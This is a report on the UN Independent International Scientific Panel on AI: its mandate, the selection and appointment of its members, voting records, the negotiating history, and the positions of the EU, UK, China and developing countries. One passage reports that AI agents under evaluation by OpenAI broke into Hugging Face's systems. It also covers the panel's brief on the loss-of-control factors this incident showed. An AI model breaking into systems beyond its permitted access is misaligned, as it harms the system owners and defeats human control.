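# Member-state positions on the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

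## What the panel is and how governments voted on it

On 12 February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the panel"). The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The panel's job is to review existing research on artificial intelligence and report to governments every year on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. It has no power to make or enforce rules.

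In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which finished in 2024 by proposing a scientific panel and a forum where all governments could discuss AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Member states took up both proposals that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations over the details, which the General Assembly settled in August 2025 in Resolution 79/325. The forum became the Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Global Dialogue"), a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

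| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| January to August 2025 | Negotiations in New York, through five published drafts |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325 without a vote |
| 25 September to 31 October 2025 | Open call for candidates |
| 4 February 2026 | Secretary-General's list of 40 names |
| 12 February 2026 | General Assembly appoints the 40 by recorded vote |
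| 3 March 2026 | First meeting of the panel; election of two co-chairs |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report |
| 6 and 7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief |
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York, with the first full report due |
| 82nd session, from September 2027 | Review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms |

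### What the resolution allows

The panel's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as Resolution 79/325. Under the resolution, the panel issues scientific assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, so it does not test AI systems or run its own experiments. It must produce one summary report a year for the Global Dialogue and may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", so no government has to request a brief or agree to its subject. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but the resolution gives governments no power to amend or approve a report. According to the UN's FAQ, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

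The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they may inform a policy choice but may not recommend or require one. The panel could report, for example, that compulsory incident reporting has made flying safer, but not that governments should impose it on AI companies. The two co-chairs have spoken more freely in person. Co-chair Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that the window to act was open and asked delegates to use it, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The resolution does not forbid this, since the rule covers what the panel publishes, but a government that wanted strict neutrality would have some grounds for complaint.

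A clause in the preamble limits the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. Guterres seemed to stretch that limit in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. When a journalist asked about the use of AI in Gaza, he replied that weaponisation was a major concern and that he hoped the panel would clarify which technologies exist and how people use them. The resolution does not allow the panel to do that for weapons, and it does not specify whether the panel may study civilian AI that has military uses.

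Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as delegates of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) named two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, so the two leading AI powers are both at the nationality limit. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as co-chairs.

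Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their term. The resolution requires donations to the panel to be made public, but not these disclosures. In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it has assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Outsiders can check such a report against members' disclosures only if the UN or the members release them.

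The Assembly gave the panel no budget. It told the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. Panel members are unpaid. At Guterres's press conference, a South African reporter pointed out that the UN was talking of running out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. Guterres answered that there would be funding for a purpose of global interest. Spain offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, held in Madrid in April, and by June Bengio was asking governments to pay for more meetings. The panel therefore depends in part on donors, and the resolution invites contributions from some that have a stake in the findings.

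### Choosing the 40 members

The Secretary-General ran the selection using criteria that the Assembly had set. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* sought "outstanding expertise" in AI, its applications (in medicine or agriculture, for example) or related fields such as ethics and international law. Applicants submitted a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat.

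Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also coordinates the panel's secretariat. Guterres called the review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, but all three reviewers belong to the UN system and now supply staff to the secretariat.

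Guterres had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, gender and geography, and to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. He also had to give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments, but he did not have to pick them. Lennon (2026) reported the resulting list in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, published by the UN's news service eight days before the vote. The list included 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regions, and Ressa later counted 33 countries represented.

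In the last step, governments voted on the list as a whole, as Mexico's representative noted with regret. A delegation that objected to one person therefore could not vote on that person separately. Ukraine, for example, supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, and abstained.

### One decision without a vote, one with

The UN General Assembly's library entry for resolution 79/325 reads "Adopted without vote", which is how most Assembly business passes. The President puts a text to the members, and it passes if nobody asks for a count. There is therefore no list of which governments were for or against the resolution. Its adoption shows only that no government chose to force a count, which is much weaker than endorsement by all 193 members.

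The UN publishes each state's choice in a recorded vote, which any member state may request. The United States requested one in February 2026, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, a press summary of the meeting. Earlier in the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed without a vote two people, one of them an American, to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that oversees the UN system.

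The United States could also have requested a recorded vote in August 2025, when the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325. That same morning, it requested one on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* covers both decisions and mentions no such request on the AI text. American opposition therefore entered the voting record only after the resolution had legally established the panel. If a majority had voted against the list of members in February, the panel would have had no members, but the resolution would have remained in force.

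The UN General Assembly's catalogue lists the President of the General Assembly as having submitted the draft of Resolution 79/325. Some accounts wrongly call the United States a sponsor, probably because they confuse the resolution with Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, an earlier text on AI that the United States led and that Resolution 79/325 cites in its preamble.

In the February vote, 117 states voted in favour, 2 voted against and 2 abstained. The other 72, more than a third of the membership, have no recorded vote. States miss votes for many reasons, so their absence does not show that they doubted the panel. A state that owes the UN two full years of contributions or more loses its vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter, and at the same meeting the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that threshold.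 Other governments may have had nobody in the room, or a delegate without instructions.

It is also common for many members to be missing from a vote tally. In the August vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States, which had no connection to AI, 59 were missing. Some of the 72 missing from the panel vote had, in effect, already backed the list of names. In February, Uruguay told the Assembly that the Group of 77 and China, the negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries, supported the list (Group of 77, 2026). The bloc has more members than the 117 that voted for the list, so a number of countries whose own spokesperson endorsed the 40 names did not vote for them.

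Paraguay and Tunisia belong to that bloc but departed from its statement. Neither is among the speakers in the UN's summary of the meeting, and the Associated Press reported their votes without giving a reason, so any account of their motives would be a guess.

### The first reports and the 2027 review

The new members had less than five months before the Geneva meeting. The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026 in its FAQ. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, with the first comprehensive one to follow in 2027. Bengio had told the Assembly in June that the panel did not have time for an exhaustive study.

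Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* in seven working groups, which covered the science of AI; its uses in society; economics; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and management and governance. Each member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also wrote that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

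Ressa told the Assembly that members had agreed across national lines with surprising ease, but that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is a fair description of how consensus treats alarming claims, but consensus presumably weakens hopeful claims too, so the report may also understate some benefits.

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, at the start of a week of digital meetings in Geneva. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, summarised the week's meetings. The panel's next publication examined a single case in much more depth. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for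 AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident. The panel found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the panel's view, stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

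The brief was the first real use of the panel's freedom to choose its own subjects, and the panel chose a leading American company. The brief also approached the limits of the panel's mandate, which covers only non-military AI. In it, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a phrase more suited to the Security Council. Two days later the Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The same account notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate that month mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

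The full report is due at the second Global Dialogue, which the Social Science Research Council's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2027* lists for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints the meeting's co-chairs, who are separate from the panel's own. After the meeting, they must consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Their work feeds into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session. Under Resolution 79/325, the Assembly "may" then consider and decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. The resolution sets no end date for the panel but doesn't guarantee that it will continue. The 40 current members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so governments could rewrite the mandate while they are still serving.

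How much the review will cover is undecided. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that a procedural decision about its scope, which almost nobody is watching, could settle the UN's role in governing AI, perhaps before a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. Schoemaker heads digital work at a UN University research centre and so is not neutral on how large that role should be. But the point about procedure holds, because a government that wanted to weaken or strengthen the panel would have reason to start with the review's terms.

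## The European Union, the United Kingdom and the dispute over government control

The main dispute in the 2025 negotiations was over whether governments should steer the panel. The Group of 77 and China wanted governments to sit on it and elect its leaders, while the European Union and other developed states wanted to keep them out. The settlement lets governments rewrite the panel's mandate at the 2027 review but not edit its reports.

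### The bloc's proposal

Costa Rica and Spain, who led the talks, started from a design that gave governments only a small role. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the first consultations on 28 February, described a panel of independent experts, with a selection committee to oversee open nominations.

On 14 March, Iraq replied on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, proposing a three-tier structure. Government representatives would form a plenary. Member states would elect a bureau, the small group that runs the body between full meetings. Independent scientists, selected on merit, would staff the working groups. Iraq rejected the selection committee as unnecessary, since states would elect the bureau and scientists would be selected using published criteria.

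The bloc argued that the panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", which required defined roles for both states and scientists. Its former negotiator, Tony Oweke, develops this argument in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities and understand their circumstances, and that if scientists work in complete isolation from governments, their findings may be sound and still go unused. The argument has some force for the roughly 160 member states that have no national on the panel, since a plenary would have given each of them a seat.

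According to Oweke, developed states "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. They were presumably worried about its credibility. Scientists are credible only if they can publish evidence that governments dislike, and many governments have an AI industry to promote or their own uses of AI to defend. If those governments elected the panel's leaders, readers could reasonably wonder what evidence the leaders had left out.

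Oweke says the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" for administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts. This understates the proposal of 14 March, which would have made governments the top tier. The bloc may have softened its position later, but Oweke also has an interest in making that position sound modest.

### The climate panel as a model

Both sides could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as a precedent. Governments help define the questions it examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, but scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. The UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, works similarly.

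A state cannot easily disown a summary it has approved, but government approval takes time and political bargaining. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and IPBES's at three, and notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A six-year cycle would be close to useless for AI, because governments that agreed on the questions in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, would have received the answers in 2026.

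However, the bloc wanted the panel to publish frequently, with annual reports and quarterly digests. Its statement of 14 March did not specify whether the plenary would approve them, so developed states' fear of approval sessions like the IPCC's went further than what the bloc had requested. Still, a plenary and an elected bureau would have put governments in a good position to demand approval rights later.

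*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, and calls it unclear whether the AI panel faces similar filtering or even sets its own agenda. The resolution is clearer than the paper suggests, since it gives governments neither line-by-line approval nor control over the agenda.

### Five drafts and a compromise

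The negotiators tried several ways of dividing power between governments, scientists and the Secretary-General.

| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | What governments could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; General Assembly elects a further 40 | No separate government body |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General | Discuss the panel's work twice a year in a "Plenary on AI" |
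| Second revision, June | Secretary-General proposes 40; General Assembly appoints them | Give views once a year |
| Third and fourth revisions, 24 June and 17 July | As in June | Give views up to twice a year |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in June | Give views up to twice a year |

The zero draft would have let states elect only the weaker of two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by a civil society project, the Secretary-General's 20 experts would have defined the research areas and overseen every publication, while the 40 elected advisers would have contributed to work that the experts led. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended filling the expert committee with people who had no direct ties to industry or government, a stricter requirement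 than governments finally adopted.

The first revision came closest to what the bloc wanted. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the Plenary on AI as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would hear from the panel and give it "input". The Plenary would also have elected half of the committee that appointed the experts, giving governments an indirect say in who was chosen.

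By June, the draft no longer included the plenary or the committee. In the second revision, the UN General Assembly would simply appoint a "closed list" that the Secretary-General had drawn up. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, reported on 17 June that the bloc was "not in a position to support" this text. According to the organisation's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the bloc also wanted arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies.

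Global Partners Digital objected to the same draft for nearly the opposite reason, calling the new appointment process too "state-centric" and seeking a broader role for groups outside government. Both complaints were partly right. The June text removed the governments' plenary, but also the committee that would have acted as an intermediary between governments and the selection of experts. The Secretary-General gained most, since he would write a list of experts that the Assembly could only accept or reject.

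Negotiators added safeguards and small concessions over the summer. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that the 24 June text required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous draft had only encouraged. The June text also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members per nationality. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July contained neither the nationality limit nor any instruction to consider government nominees. The final resolution includes both, so negotiators must have restored them in the last six weeks of negotiations.

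The Group of 77 gave up its proposals for a plenary and an elected bureau. In return, the General Assembly, where the group's 134 members are a large majority, gained the power to appoint the panel's members, and the Secretary-General had to consider government nominees. The group also had the selection committee removed. Developed states secured a panel that elects its own leaders and publishes without government approval, but they accepted a vote on its members and a review at which a majority could change its terms.

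The compromise also left the panel's rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making undecided. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides such rules, but this panel has no plenary. Governments could have written the rules into the resolution instead, but they could not agree on them and, in Oweke's words, adopted a "vague resolution out of political expediency". The panel therefore has to write the rules that bind its own members, and much of what the EU and the UK have since asked of it concerns those rules.

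### The European Union

The EU supported both the panel and the UN's role in AI from the start. At the meeting that launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke for the EU and called the UN "an appropriate forum" for dealing with the global impact of new technologies (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, 2025). She asked for panel members from law, ethics, economics and culture as well as computer science. She also linked the effort to human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, and offered to share the EU's experience with its AI Act.

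In February 2026, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea. According to the United Nations summary, it called on the panel's 40 members to uphold the panel's scientific excellence and independence, which would be "essential to its legitimacy". A year earlier, the bloc that wanted governments to help run the panel had also appealed to legitimacy, arguing that it would come from their involvement, whereas the EU held that it depended on the panel keeping its distance from governments.

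The EU asked its most detailed questions when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), published a longer text than the one its delegate read out. In the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the EU argued that organisations with ties to panel members should have no access to the panel's internal deliberations. It asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, "especially given that many members have affiliations with major tech companies", AI laboratories or national research institutes. Many national institutes depend on government funding, so the EU was also asking about state influence. It also asked how the panel would settle scientific disagreements and show them in its report.

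The EU suggested nine themes for the panel's briefs, including children, the labour market, human rights due diligence and the environment, and did not see this as conflicting with the panel's independence. It also asked whether the panel would pay equal attention to industrial AI and robots, because many reports cover only language models and the prospect of human-level AI. The panel was free to ignore these suggestions, so the EU had much less control over its work than a plenary would have allowed. The panel's first brief was on loss of control, which the EU's list did not name.

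The EU was also more willing to involve UN agencies. Braže wanted them to help the Secretary-General choose members and to support the secretariat, so as to avoid duplication. Oweke recalls that governments as a group were warier, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. Governments did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The July draft pointed instead to a working group drawn from across the UN system, but the office now coordinates the secretariat.

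The EU also disagreed with the bloc about who should take part. In March 2025, the bloc had wanted governments to lead policy discussions at the Global Dialogue, with companies, academics and civil society in a separate track. The EU wanted governments and these groups to meet together. In Geneva in July 2026, Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, said that involving all these groups was as important as having every UN member present, according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The meeting drew more than 4,200 participants and representatives of over 170 countries, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

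### The United Kingdom

The UK did not join the statement that Cyprus read out in February. Its representative spoke separately and focused more on the panel's methods than on its values. He compared the panel to AI, which people will adopt only if they trust it. He urged the panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish them. This was a practical response to the gap in the resolution, because it would let governments see rules that they were not going to write.

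In June, the UK again asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how panellists had shared the drafting with non-members, according to the automatic record in UN Transcripts. The UK also encouraged a clear focus on core scientific questions, which in its view include how quickly AI spreads and how it enters critical sectors. It supported capacity building (helping countries use and govern AI) but stressed access to expertise and methods for evaluating AI systems rather than infrastructure alone.

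The UK was also concerned about duplication, and its delegate asked how the panel would define its scope and avoid repeating existing work. The UK had a stake in this because it had launched the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel.

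Ressa addressed the question at the end of the meeting. She called the safety report an important source, said that the panel had relied on its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks, and told delegates that they would see it cited. Her answer explained why the panel need not redo the work, but not how the two reports should divide the subject. Some of the panel's conclusions about risk therefore draw on an assessment that one of its co-chairs led. Using a relevant review is not improper, but agreement between the two reports should count for less than agreement between two separate groups of scientists.

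### How independent the panel is

Protecting the panel from technology companies caused far less argument than the role of governments. Oweke recalls widespread agreement on it during the negotiations, and several developing countries raised it again in June 2026. Pakistan asked for safeguards because large companies dominate AI research and infrastructure, while Uganda warned against both national and commercial monopolies.

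Yet four of the 40 members hold their main posts at large US technology firms, by Oweke's count. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds, along with government. There is a reasonable case for including them, since companies know things about their most advanced systems that outsiders do not. The four cannot outvote the other 36, but they may know more about the systems under discussion, and their colleagues may defer to them. The Oxford test would have kept them out of the body that controlled the reports.

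Ukraine abstained in February over concerns about an expert's ties to the Russian state. Its representative said that, "based on available information", the expert, whom Russia had nominated, had close links with several Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. Ukraine had few other options because the resolution does not specify which links should disqualify a candidate.

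The co-chairs described their safeguards in June. Ressa distinguished interest in the panel's work, which she considered healthy, from interference in it. She listed continuing disclosure of conflicts, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. Members raise any concerns about undue influence internally. These measures should make it harder for an employer or a ministry to see a draft. They do less to reassure outsiders, who have to take the co-chairs' word that members follow them.

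Bengio explained that at the end of drafting, each panel member could review the whole report and either sign off or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the text but could not block publication. Nobody refused. Ressa added that any member could challenge the wording and that dissent "stays visible". However, Tucker and colleagues found that the published report presented a smooth consensus, with only a general note that "no member endorses every point". Readers therefore cannot tell which findings divided the panel, although the EU and the UK had both asked how it would deal with disagreement.

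Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, also examined funding. The preliminary report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from technology. It does not disclose the amounts, any conditions or individual members' declared interests. Two of the three governments belong to the EU, which had resisted giving governments any means of influence. Tucker and colleagues do not regard the donations as evidence of capture, and they propose pooling contributions so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report.

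Other scientific bodies already do more to manage conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations, set up a similar committee and adopt rules on when members must step aside. Virginia Dignum, one of the five authors, supported creating the panel and sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

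Companies could also influence the panel through the evidence it reviews, which disclosure would not address. The panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel's own claims about AI's capabilities rest heavily on material, such as benchmark scores, from developers and groups close to them. The panel may only review existing research, so it cannot easily avoid this reliance, but it could state how it allows for the bias.

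The questions about donors became sharper on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed reported on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a donor is weaker evidence of influence than a changed finding, and the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, published four days earlier, would be surprising if OpenAI's backers were dictating its conclusions. But donors could also influence which subjects the panel covers. Tucker and colleagues had already complained in July that the panel gave catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how it had ranked them.

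## China and the developing countries on inclusion and capacity building

In 2025 the Group of 77 and China gave up its proposal for a government plenary, but it also had demands about what the panel should study and whom its work should help. The bloc told the Geneva meeting in July 2026 that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". China makes many of the same demands and has built a diplomatic programme around them. Other members, India above all, want things from the panel that the bloc's joint statements omit or even contradict.

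### What the developing countries want

When the negotiations opened in January 2025, the Group of 77 raised the digital divide first. Many of its members lack the connections, equipment and trained people needed for serious use of AI. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, while the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

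The Group of 77 wants impartial science because few of its members can test advanced AI themselves. Uganda's delegate told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that developing countries lack even basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate such systems, according to UN Transcripts. Morocco's delegate said governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. The group hopes the panel's guidance will help its members design their own policies and gain "technological autonomy". According to the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the alternative is deeper dependence on outside systems, including some that companies have trained on developing countries' own data.

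The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Developing countries also want evidence from their own regions. In February 2025, the Group of 77 asked that the panel be able to commission studies where research on developing countries was missing. The request failed, so the panel may only review existing research, and most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries.

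In June 2026, Indonesia suggested that involving researchers from the Global South and using more regional case studies would be a partial remedy. Uganda asked how the panel would use African data and expertise. The EU, which had opposed the bloc over government control, asked a very similar question about how the panel would capture AI's impact where data is scarce.

The remaining demands are for computing power, data, finance and technology. In January 2026, the Group of 77 called for financing, capacity building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". In June it asked the panel how to overcome barriers created by intellectual property and how to make financing predictable. The panel can't supply any of these, but its findings could help the bloc in negotiations over money, including on the Secretary-General's proposals for voluntary financing of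 AI capacity building. The bloc has welcomed those proposals.

The Group of 77 joined the consensus on the August 2025 compromise, Resolution 79/325, but warned that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". Capacity building came first among those priorities. The others were a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Global Dialogue and a "strong intergovernmental framework". These priorities suggest that the bloc could again seek a larger role for governments at the 2027 review.

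### China's position

China endorsed the bloc's statement in June 2026 but also issues its own statements, which deal more with the balance of power between states. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, set out China's policy in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), a speech at the launch of the Global Dialogue. Ma called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and said that governance could not belong to wealthy nations alone. He also urged countries to resist stretching the concept of national security and to stop AI from becoming an instrument of hegemony. He named no country but was presumably referring to American export controls on advanced chips.

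When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, China urged the members to make capacity building a "core issue" in their work, according to the United Nations. Because the panel reviews research, it could do this only by studying which kinds of help work. In June, China's delegate made a similar request, for a report identifying the best practices in international cooperation. This is a reasonable research question, though China runs its own cooperation programmes and would benefit if the report favoured them.

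In the same speech, the delegate said the world did not want an "AI iron curtain" and called for countries to share AI knowledge and open-source technology. The phrase comes from an automatic transcript by UN Transcripts, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the idea matches China's official texts. A month earlier, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, promoted open-source AI and warned against a "game of the rich countries and the wealthy" in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026).

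The panel's preliminary report supports part of the case for openness. Anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it, sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer cannot cut off access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. The panel warned that these risks become more serious as open models approach dangerous capabilities.

China's support for the panel is one part of a larger programme, whose components have confusingly similar names.

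| Date | Initiative | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | President Xi Jinping's proposal for governing AI |
| 2024 | General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building | Chinese-led text, adopted by consensus |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | Training and projects in health, farming, education and disaster warning |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Plan for international cooperation on AI |
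| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed intergovernmental body, tentatively based in Shanghai |
| September 2025 | AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative | Cooperation on using AI across industries |

China and Zambia also lead a Group of Friends on AI capacity building at the UN. In two years the group held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which drew nearly 200 representatives of member states, by Fu's count. These events are useful but small compared with the needs the Group of 77 describes.

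The World AI Cooperation Organization is the most ambitious of these projects. In June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up preparations for it and that all parties were welcome to join, according to the Chinese state media article *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July.

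### Support for development or a bid for influence

Chinese officials present all this as support for development. Ma described the new organisation as a response to calls from the Global South and expected it and the Global Dialogue to reinforce each other. He also said that the 2024 action plan had directly benefited people around the world, although he gave no figures. Zambia's role in the Group of Friends shows that at least one African government considers the work worthwhile.

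Analysts in Washington and London put more weight on influence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that China has ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for governing AI. The Brookings Institution paper also summarises a closed discussion among anonymous participants in July 2026. Some noted that China was offering to help countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. But speakers also described the new organisation as "more of an optics exercise", with few African signatories and no Western ones.

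Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) places the organisation alongside Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure chip and AI supply chains, and argues that the UN process cannot compete with either. The United States government fears authoritarian influence over AI governance.

The two readings are compatible. A country that gives others free models, training and a new organisation gains influence over them, and the recipients may still be better off. The capacity China delivers is therefore a better test than its motives. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that China had built more capacity abroad through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. They also saw Chinese companies becoming less open under commercial pressure. If that continued, it would weaken the development case. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from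 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all competitors of Chinese AI companies, though it states that donors do not influence its findings.

China's place in the bloc is also awkward because the bloc complains that a few countries control AI, and China, its largest member, is one of them. The panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and all other countries together 10%. Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models that year, compared with 13 from all countries other than China and the United States. Okolo and Raji put China's share of AI patents at almost 70%. But when the bloc calls for technology transfer, it singles out developed countries, and China does not count itself as one.

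### Differences within the bloc

The June 2026 session showed how much disagreement the joint statements obscure. India endorsed the bloc's statement but took a much narrower view of the panel's job. In the official text of the speech, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), Ambassador Harish Parvathaneni called for strict adherence to the mandate governments had negotiated. He accepted that AI's risks deserved rigorous study but said they "should not become the sole focus of the Panel's work". India wanted equal attention to how developing countries could use AI in health, education, farming and public services.

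Morocco also asked the panel to explain what AI does for development as well as what could go wrong. Its delegate said that two countries held over 60% of AI patents, that only a third of Africa's population was online, and that there was hardly any data on the AI divide for some countries. He wanted the first report to name the divide and explain how to close it.

Others worried more about harm. Algeria cited experts' warnings that AI systems are becoming too powerful and too autonomous, and asked where countries with limited resources should concentrate their efforts. Kenya raised bias, misinformation, privacy and job losses, and called for independent oversight of AI systems. Bangladesh worried about jobs in garments, freelancing and outsourced services, and feared that large technology companies could one day exploit poorer countries' dependence. India's request for balance therefore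 did not represent all developing countries, some of which see the risks as a development problem in their own right.

Brazil spoke mostly about institutions, calling the UN the most legitimate, inclusive and appropriate forum for discussing AI and warning against splitting the work among rival bodies. It wanted technical standards that let systems from different suppliers work together, which it considered an economic necessity for developing countries. It also prioritized protecting democracy from deepfakes and coordinated manipulation.

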